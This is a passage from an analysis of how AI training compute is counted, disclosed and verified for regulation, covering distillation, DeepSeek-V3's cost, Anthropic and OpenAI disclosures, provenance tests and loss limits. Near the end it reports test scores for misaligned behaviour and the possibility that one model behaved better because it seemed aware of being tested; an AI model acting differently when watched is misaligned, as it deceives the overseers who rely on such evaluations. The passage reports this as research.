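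A teacher model may also predate the EU rules. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a new student model may have complete documentation while its teacher has none yet.

### What developers publish

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company wanted to "be extremely transparent". *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) quotes the remark and argues that AI companies should have to publish their training compute, since they already track it. Erben and colleagues also expect every major developer to track its compute carefully, because it costs so much, but they describe reporting it as unusual.

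Requiring developers to publish compute figures would not be enough without agreed rules for the count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no generally accepted standard for compute accounting. Financial accounting has shared rules that let investors compare two firms, but even the divisions of one large company may keep incompatible records of compute. S's developer could honestly publish any of 2.4 × 10^24, 1.04 × 10^25 or 4.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

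The models discussed in earlier sections show how uneven current practice is:

| Model | What the developer gave | Earlier model identified | Not covered by those figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chip-hours and their rental cost | R1, as a source of training data | R1's training, earlier experiments |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Active parameters, tokens of new synthetic text | Qwen3-30B-A3B, as generator | Text the generator had to read |
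| Trinity Large | Active parameters, training tokens, synthetic tokens | None for the synthetic data | The generator's size |
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | Chip-hours for the distillation stage | Larger Qwen3 models, as teachers | The teachers' training |
| Composer 2 | Shares of compute | Kimi K2.5, as base | FLOP for either share |
| o3 | Ten times the training compute of o1 | GPT-4o, as base, according to SemiAnalysis | o1's total |

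Developers of open models tend to disclose the number of active parameters and training tokens. Outsiders can put these into the short formula to estimate training compute, and can choose a counting convention afterwards. Cursor and OpenAI gave ratios, which outsiders can't convert into amounts of compute without at least one absolute number.

Developers can disclose a FLOP figure without making clear which compute it counts. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of its models from that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, only a separate clarification on social media established that this included reinforcement learning and other post-training. For a distilled model, readers would also need to know whether the figure included the teacher's forward passes and the compute used to generate synthetic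 data.

Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can check. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, they compare it to the records that companies already send to financial regulators. The developer would list each activity, explain its estimates and justify anything it left out. For S, with the discarded work from the second section and distillation from T's full probabilities, the report might contain:

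- S's successful run: 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, of which safety training took 2.4 × 10^22
- T's forward passes: 8 × 10^24
- Abandoned branch: 6 × 10^23
- Small trial models: 2.4 × 10^23
- T's own training, listed separately: 3 × 10^25

A regulator could use these five lines to calculate the total under any of the conventions, and the developer would no longer have to decide which convention is right before reporting.

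### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

The best-known dispute about such a figure concerns V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its report on the model, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours covered pre-training, an extension to longer texts and post-training. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

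The number of GPU-hours is plausible. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would take about 57 days to supply that many, which is at the lower end of the usual two to four months for a large run.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless call the figure misleadingly low. V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1, and the $5.6 million did not include R1's training, the cost of which was not public when they wrote. They conclude that the true costs behind V3 were "much greater", and warn that a law with the same gap would encourage developers to move work into whatever it exempts.

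DeepSeek used an internal model from the R1 series to generate reasoning examples for V3, but it also made the published R1 by further training V3's base model. Adding all of R1's training to V3's total would count V3's pre-training twice, because only the extra training that turned the base into R1 is new. In the material published with its *Nature* article in 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000, or 5% of V3's cost, which brings the total to $5.87 million. The internal model that generated V3's examples was not the published R1 and may have cost more or less, particularly if it started from a different base.

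Casper and colleagues are right that DeepSeek's figure leaves out a teacher model, and that a law should not let developers do this unnoticed. But the teacher was probably a small part of the missing compute. Research and experiments likely used far more, and DeepSeek had said openly that it was not counting them. The figure is misleading mainly when people quote it as the cost of developing V3 or compare it with another company's whole research budget.

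Quoting the cost in dollars made the confusion worse. A rental price of $2 an hour doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The chip-hours are more useful to disclose, because the dollar cost of the same run would change with the rental price.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Some companies have begun to publish figures for the whole company instead of for single models. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released three measurements of its own development work: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic said it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

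About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The share was about 12% for research and development that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these low estimates because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for running safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. It also cautioned that safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share understates the effort.

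Anthropic did not count mixed work as safety research, whereas a developer near a threshold would prefer to count it if safety training were exempt. Including mixed work would presumably have made Anthropic's share look better, which is a reason to treat the 6% as a floor. The measurement still depends on how the company sorted its own workloads, and it covers a single week, which may not be typical.

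Anthropic's IPO filing gives a broader split. The company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development (R&D), and less than a third to serving customers. At the 2024 prices used earlier, half of the $8.9 billion would buy about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 600 times the EU threshold for systemic risk. The R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and several models, and the split does not show how much went to each.

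Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its measurements. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Under an earlier form of such access, the evaluation group METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore learn that an independent group examined the evidence, but they cannot repeat the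 examination themselves.

A full record of training compute would raise the same conflict, because it would reveal model sizes and data amounts, which competitors want to know. A developer could give the itemised figures to an auditor and publish only the totals and the counting convention it used.

**Logging every workload.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track and report its compute use. For each job on its chips, the company would record in a database the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or system that started the job, the model and the data. It would then adjust for the different speeds of its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish each category's share of its compute. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20% under an agreement to slow down.

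Dean and Larsen want to verify such a slowdown, so they don't need totals per model, but a log that records the model and data for every job could also supply them. For S, an auditor would search for jobs that trained S, jobs in which T processed S's training text and jobs that generated text for S. The log would also include entries for trial models and abandoned branches, although somebody would have to decide which project they belonged to.

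The paper describes the basic version of its scheme as unreliable, because a company under pressure could mislabel jobs or keep some out of the log. It argues that with stronger auditing, the error could stay at about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. Nobody has yet put this design into practice at a large AI company.

### Checking a declared total

Without access to such a log, a regulator can start by comparing the provider's parameter-based and hardware-based compute estimates. Even when the provider reports honestly, the two differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. They would therefore treat a gap as evidence of a false report only if it was implausibly large, for example more than tenfold. A third estimate, based on the energy used in training, would make it harder to falsify the figures consistently.

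R1 shows how useful a hardware record can be. Epoch AI estimated that its reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek's reported cost of $294,000, at $2 an hour, corresponds to 147,000 hours on H800s. The chips would perform only 5.2 × 10^23 operations in that time even at their full speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and about 10^23 at 20% utilisation. Calculations with 8-bit numbers run up to twice as fast, but the estimate was probably still several times too high, which nobody outside DeepSeek could have known without the hours.

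This comparison can reveal arithmetic errors, though, but not computation missing from both estimates. Suppose S's developer leaves T's forward passes out of both. The two estimates would then agree at about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true cumulative total is 1.04 × 10^25, more than four times as high. Even if the developer left the passes out of only one estimate, the two would differ by well under a factor of ten. A regulator therefore has to ask which models ran during the project before it checks the figures.

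The Commission's exclusions make compute counts harder to check. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals little about how a company trains its models, but it cannot separate operations that count from operations that don't if both ran on the same chips. A provider that wanted to prove the difference might need dedicated chips for each kind of work. They therefore advised against excluding particular techniques from the count. Logs of individual chips would not solve the problem either, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they would accept averages for the whole cluster.

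A regulator who doubts a model provider's figures could ask the cloud company that rents out the chips. That company knows how many chips were used and for how long, and it can often recognise the type of work. Tens of thousands of chips running for weeks on a fast shared network suggest a large training run. More detailed data on traffic between the chips could help distinguish training from serving customers.

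Such records mostly give an upper limit on training compute, because the cloud company sees how much capacity a customer rented but not what each operation was for. They can also miss part of a derived model's compute. At 40% utilisation, training S takes about 1.7 million H100 hours and T's forward passes take another 5.6 million. If the developer trained S at one cloud company but ran T at another and stored its probabilities, the first company's records would look like those of an ordinary small model. Only someone who also had the second company's records could find the other three quarters of the compute.

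Large developers own or closely control much of their hardware, and in those cases the cloud company's records are hardly independent evidence. The EU would also need help from other countries, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary arrangement in which model providers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance.

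To find undeclared training runs, a regulator first needs to know who has enough chips. It could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Regulators could also map clusters from public announcements, chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

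Outside estimates of chip capacity work for finding companies, but much less well for finding models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, divided about evenly between research and serving users. S's 1.7 million chip-hours equal one hour of the 2025 capacity, so an outside estimate of a company's chips could not reveal whether it had trained one more model of this size.

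Employees know more than any of these records show. A member of the training team could simply report that S had a teacher, and the AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Chips could also log the computation they perform in a form that inspectors can check. This could catch false totals and hidden runs, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology isn't ready and would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

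### Models that perform too well

A regulator can also compare a finished model's performance with what scaling laws predict for its declared compute. If the model does much better, its developer may have left some compute out. The check requires no trade secrets, and the regulator could apply it to any model on the market, including those far below the threshold.

Its weakness is that loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss translates into a large difference in compute. Suppose that among ordinarily trained models

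loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. A regulator who measures a model's loss can calculate the compute it implies:

implied compute = declared compute × (expected loss / measured loss)^20

| Measured loss compared with expectation | Implied compute, if S declares 2.4 × 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 3.4% lower | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 5% lower | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 10% lower | 2 × 10^25 |

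If a developer reported only half its compute, its model would be just 3.4% better than the reported figure predicts. Better data or a better design could easily explain that difference, so the check would miss most moderate underreporting. It could catch a developer that reported a tenth or a hundredth of the true figure.

It would also flag honest developers who used distillation. S learns from T's probabilities as well as from the text, so its loss can be lower than that of a model trained in the ordinary way with the same declared compute. If the loss is 10% lower, S looks like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if its developer correctly declared every operation in S's own training.

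For example, the distilled Qwen3 model described in the section on distillation outscored the version trained with reinforcement learning after about a tenth of the chip time. An inspector who knew only the reinforcement learning version's result would wrongly conclude that the developer of the distilled model had hidden about nine tenths of the chip time.

Counting the teacher's forward passes does not reliably solve the problem. When S learns from T's full probabilities, those passes raise the total to 1.04 × 10^25, which would explain much of the surprise. But in the on-policy distillation example, distillation added only 2% to S's pre-training compute, even counting both models, so the check would flag that student too under any convention that leaves out T's own training.

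Newly published data may make the check somewhat more precise. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also notes that AI companies rarely share such data. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, among other measurements, to set limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pre-training loss is useful to a regulator because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Comparing it with pre-training compute would therefore clear a model such as the distilled Qwen3, whose unusual gain came after pre-training, but not S if T had taught it during pre-training.

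The regulator should treat a high score for the declared compute as a reason to ask questions, starting with whether the model had a teacher. If it did, the regulator can compare S with other distilled models instead of with models that learned from text alone. This depends on the developer answering truthfully, so the regulator also needs a way to check the answer.

### Tracing where a model came from

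If inspectors have the weights of both models, they can test directly whether one started from the other. Training begins from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. In a layer with 100 million weights, the correlation between two unrelated models would typically be around

1 / √(10^8) = 0.0001

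Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy of S would have a correlation with S thousands of times higher than an unrelated model would. The chance of a false alarm is tiny. The test works the same way for a merged model, whose weights are an average of its constituents' weights, and for a student made by removing parts of its teacher.

A developer could try to hide the origin by reordering the units within a layer, which changes the position of every weight but not the model's answers. Inspectors would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights. Searching for the best match would also somewhat increase the correlations they find between unrelated models, so they would need to raise the limit. Very long further training could also weaken the link.

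The test can confirm that one model descends from another through merging or reused weights, cases in which the Commission counts the earlier training. It cannot detect ordinary distillation, for which the Commission leaves that training out. S starts from its own random weights, so its final weights would correlate with T's no more than with any other model's.

To detect distillation, inspectors have to compare what the models write. They could give S and T the same questions and measure how often the answers agree, correcting for chance as Pacchiardi and colleagues do when comparing a modified model with its original. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since two good models agree on most questions that have a right answer. Shared mistakes and unusual word choices are stronger evidence. Inspectors also need to compare T with several unrelated models of similar ability. If those agree with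 T at a corrected rate of 0.45 to 0.5 and S agrees at 0.65, S probably learned from T or from something T wrote.

A developer that collected web pages containing T's answers, as DeepSeek said it had done with answers from OpenAI's models, could have a model that resembles T without having used T itself. The comparison can show that T's text reached S, but not who put it there or how much compute T used to write it.

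Error rates also matter more when a regulator checks many models. Suppose it tests 1,000 models for descent from T, 50 of them are T's students, and the test detects 90% of students but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The test would flag 45 students and 19 unrelated models, so about three in ten flagged models would be false positives. If only five of the 1,000 were students, about four in five flagged models would be false positives. Such a test is better suited to cases where the regulator already has another reason for suspicion.

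T's owner could prepare stronger evidence in advance. When it suspects that an account is collecting answers for distillation, it could add harmless invented details to those answers, such as the name of a village that does not exist. If it plants 20 such details and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of guessing each one, the chance that the unrelated model reproduces five or more is only about one in 700,000. The owner would have to plant the details where they could not mislead other customers, and keep them off the web. A careful student developer might also filter them out, so their absence would not prove that the model was trained without T's answers.

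## Whether the totals track capability and risk

Laws that use training compute as a trigger assume that, among models built in similar ways at about the same time, those trained with more compute are more capable. They also assume that a given total corresponds to roughly the same capability from year to year, and that more capable models are more dangerous. The first assumption is well supported, but the link between compute and capability weakens quickly as methods improve, and capability is only one of the things that make a model dangerous.

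### More compute, same methods

Meta's Llama models allow a fairly clean comparison, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation on similar amounts of text. It used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, released in July 2023, and about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, released a year later. The compute figures in the table come from the short formula, and the scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

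| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^22 | 94.5 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 103.4 |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 4.1 × 10^23 | 102.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |

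In each generation the largest model scored highest. A smaller model outscored a larger one only in Llama 2, where the 13-billion-parameter version scored above the 34-billion one. That difference is well within the margin of error, which is wide for older models. The error range for Llama 3.1 405B is 115 to 131. A tenfold increase in compute added about 19 points in Llama 2 but only about 7 in Llama 3.1.

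Even here, "the same methods" has to include post-training. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model pre-trained on about as much text as its predecessor. Llama 3.3 scored 126.9, nearly as high as Llama 3.1 405B, with about a sixth of the compute.

### The same total in different years

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B took similar amounts of compute and got similar scores, which might suggest that a total keeps its meaning for at least a year. But Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on far more text than is efficient for its size, so that it would be cheap to run. That choice hides some of the progress in methods. Four larger models, all with totals close to the 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of student S's own training, show the change more clearly:

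| Model | Version from | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 114.6 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | 140.4 |

Kimi K2 scored almost 13 points more than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not Kimi K2.

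These comparisons depend on an index that can place PaLM and Kimi K2 on one scale, although developers tested them on largely different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how this works. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

test score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. It does not use compute or release dates, so any trend in capability with either comes from the scores.

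With such a scale, one can estimate how quickly algorithms improve. If models with a fixed amount of compute gain *a* points a year, and ten times the compute adds *g* points at a fixed date, then

yearly efficiency gain = 10^(a/g)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of about six each year, a faster decline than earlier estimates. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could use 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

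The result is sensitive to *g*, as the two tables show. From PaLM to Kimi K2, models with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP gained 7.9 points a year. That implies a 2.6-fold yearly efficiency gain using Llama 2's 19 points per tenfold increase in compute, and an almost 13-fold gain using Llama 3.1's 7 points. Sixfold lies between the two, but a regulator should not base a precise adjustment on it.

There may not be a single rate. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger runs. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Small experiments could therefore greatly underestimate the efficiency gain for a model of teacher T's size.

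### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In December 2026 Anthropic confirmed that its own totals had become a poor guide to capability. It had trained models with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with far less, and some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that recent gains had come mostly from algorithmic progress and that pre-training loss reflects capability much better than total training compute does. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. The developer would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

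Outside estimates of Claude's training compute had mostly been too high. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic had used about half as many chips, 16-bit numbers and less text per parameter. Nesov also pointed out that the disclosure referred only to "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations.

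Kaplan's article also responded to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by pre-training loss. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity, which is the ordinary loss from the section on distillation, averaged over all the tokens in a text. OpenAI's values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

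Most of the fall in log-perplexity came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI used a small amount of text from its own codebase and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the shape of the curve may partly reflect the way log-perplexity was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises both concerns but doubts that they explain the drop.

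Better algorithms are one possible cause. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the larger clusters it had built in the meantime. The curve plots loss by date, so it can't separate these causes. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether a given compute total still indicates the same level of capability.

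#### Equal loss, unequal capability

Pre-training loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pre-training. The following figures are from 机器之心's report. The capability scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss values are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
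|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which favours Claude in comparisons between the companies. This difference in testing does not explain the score differences within each company, and Epoch AI's public index shows the same order, with the Sonnets at 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6, GPT-4.5 at 137.2 and o3 at 146.8.

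A compute total that stops at the end of pre-training would be the same for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, since o1 and o3 reportedly use GPT-4o as their base. Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning would put the three in the right order. It might still not put o3 above GPT-4.5, if GPT-4.5's larger pre-training run took more compute than GPT-4o's pre-training and o3's reinforcement learning combined. OpenAI has not published either total.

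### How much comes from stronger models

Some apparent algorithmic progress is probably due to distillation. Efficiency estimates compare a model's capabilities with its own training compute, so anything a student learns from a teacher looks like a better training method. Suppose S, trained on T's full probabilities, performs as well as a model that took 10^25 FLOP in ordinary training. If we count only S's own 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the method looks about four times as efficient as ordinary training. Including T's forward passes brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the method is no more efficient than ordinary training.

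The same question applies to the real models in the tables. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1, and Kimi K2 came out when models' answers were already common in training data. Neither developer has shown what its model would have scored without this help. If much of the sixfold gain depends on stronger models, some developers should benefit more than others. Those behind the frontier can catch up with less compute, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from unless it keeps one in-house as a teacher.

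Researchers could test this directly by calculating a narrow and a broad total for many models released at about the same time and checking which total better predicts the models' capability scores. If the release dates were far apart, the broad total could look better simply because it correlates with release date, since newer models tend to be more capable and to use more synthetic data. Developers would also have to disclose the teacher's size and the number of generated tokens, including rejected ones.

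Experiments on individual techniques suggest that a broad count will track capability only in some cases. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's quality depends on how good its teacher is, regardless of how much compute the teacher's training took. Niklaus and colleagues found that data from a generator that used 27 times as much compute was no better. A broad count should therefore work well when a developer runs a good teacher for longer, but badly when the developer uses a needlessly large generator. The student's own compute and the teacher's capability score, used as separate variables, may predict capability better.

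### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out what a model tends to do, what safeguards it has and who can change it. Small amounts of later training affect all of these, and sometimes capability as well.

Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to express such changes in compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points on some test, and fine-tuning S adds 7. The compute-equivalent gain is

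10^(7/10) ≈ 5

On that test, S performs like a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Davidson and colleagues reviewed tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that runs a model in several steps), selecting among answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For S, 1% is 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the European Commission's one-third limit for outsiders. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on one test does not carry over to everything a model can do.

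In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects but much worse on biological threats, even though their compute totals were nearly the same. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on such threats, while safeguards that developers add after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much.

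Fine-tuning S on 300 million tokens would take 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $25 of compute at the 2024 prices used earlier. The one-third limit is about 22,000 times higher. Any compute threshold low enough to cover an attack of this size would also cover ordinary fine-tuners.

The base model still limits what an attacker can achieve. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, to see what a malicious user might achieve with it. OpenAI reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the resulting model was weaker than o3, which the company rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. A compute total can therefore give some indication of the worst an attacker could do with a model, but very little of how safe the released version is.

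A model's tendency to misbehave does not simply follow its capability either. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the models got larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 seemed the most aware that it was being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. If the pattern is real, the models with the highest compute totals are less likely to misbehave but could do more damage when they do.

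### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that current thresholds are likely to fail. Smaller models often outperform larger ones. Better data, distillation and extra computation when answering all improve models without adding much to the total. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends adjusting them as models change and combining compute with other signs of risk.

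Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but they reply that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look. They say it should not determine which safety measures a developer must take, because tests of the model can do that better. Erben and colleagues likewise want thresholds to pick out the most advanced models. The AI Act partly follows this design. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold, considering its benchmark results, training data and how many businesses use it.

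This answers Hooker's objection about models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, since the closer look can correct those errors. It works less well for capable models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model only after finding it, and the threshold was supposed to be the way to find it. California's law doesn't provide for designation by capability, so it has no other way to cover a model that its threshold misses.

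Anthropic's disclosure showed that this gap exists in practice as well as in theory. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for California, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

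Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues propose, the threshold should rise in years when the leading developers train with much more compute, and could fall when they don't. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall steadily as methods improve. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, and S would be above it. Three years after that, it would be below 10^22, and the law would cover university projects. A compute threshold can therefore cover every model with a dangerous ability for only the first year or two, though it can still be used to cover the most advanced models.

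### What other measures do with a derived model

The alternatives differ in how they would treat S, depending on how its developer improved it:

| Measure | S learns from T during pre-training | S goes through reinforcement learning | S makes 100 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rises only if T's work counts | Rises, often slightly | No change |
| Effective compute | Rises if the adjustment includes distillation | Rises if the adjustment includes the gain | No change |
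| Pre-training loss | Improves | No change | No change |
| Capability index | Improves | Improves | Improves if the test allows 100 attempts |
| Developer's spending | Rises if the developer pays to run T | Rises | Rises only if serving customers counts |

**Effective compute** multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for two years, S's effective compute is 36 times 2.4 × 10^24, or 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in terms of older methods. With the yearly gains of 2.6 and 13 calculated above, it ranges from 1.6 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. An average adjustment would also be the same whether or not S had a teacher. If the regulator adjusted for distillation and also counted T's forward passes, it would count the teacher's help twice. Testing S itself would give the most accurate adjustment, but a regulator that had tested S would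 no longer need the compute figure. Effective compute is more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether a law covers a particular model.

**Loss limits**, as Pachocki proposes them, would temporarily bar developers from training models below an agreed loss. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as quickly as most tests, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It also handles distillation in pre-training well, because what S learns from T lowers S's loss. The regulator does not have to know T's size, trace the synthetic data or choose a counting convention. The same goes for a merged model, since the regulator can measure the loss of the merged weights.

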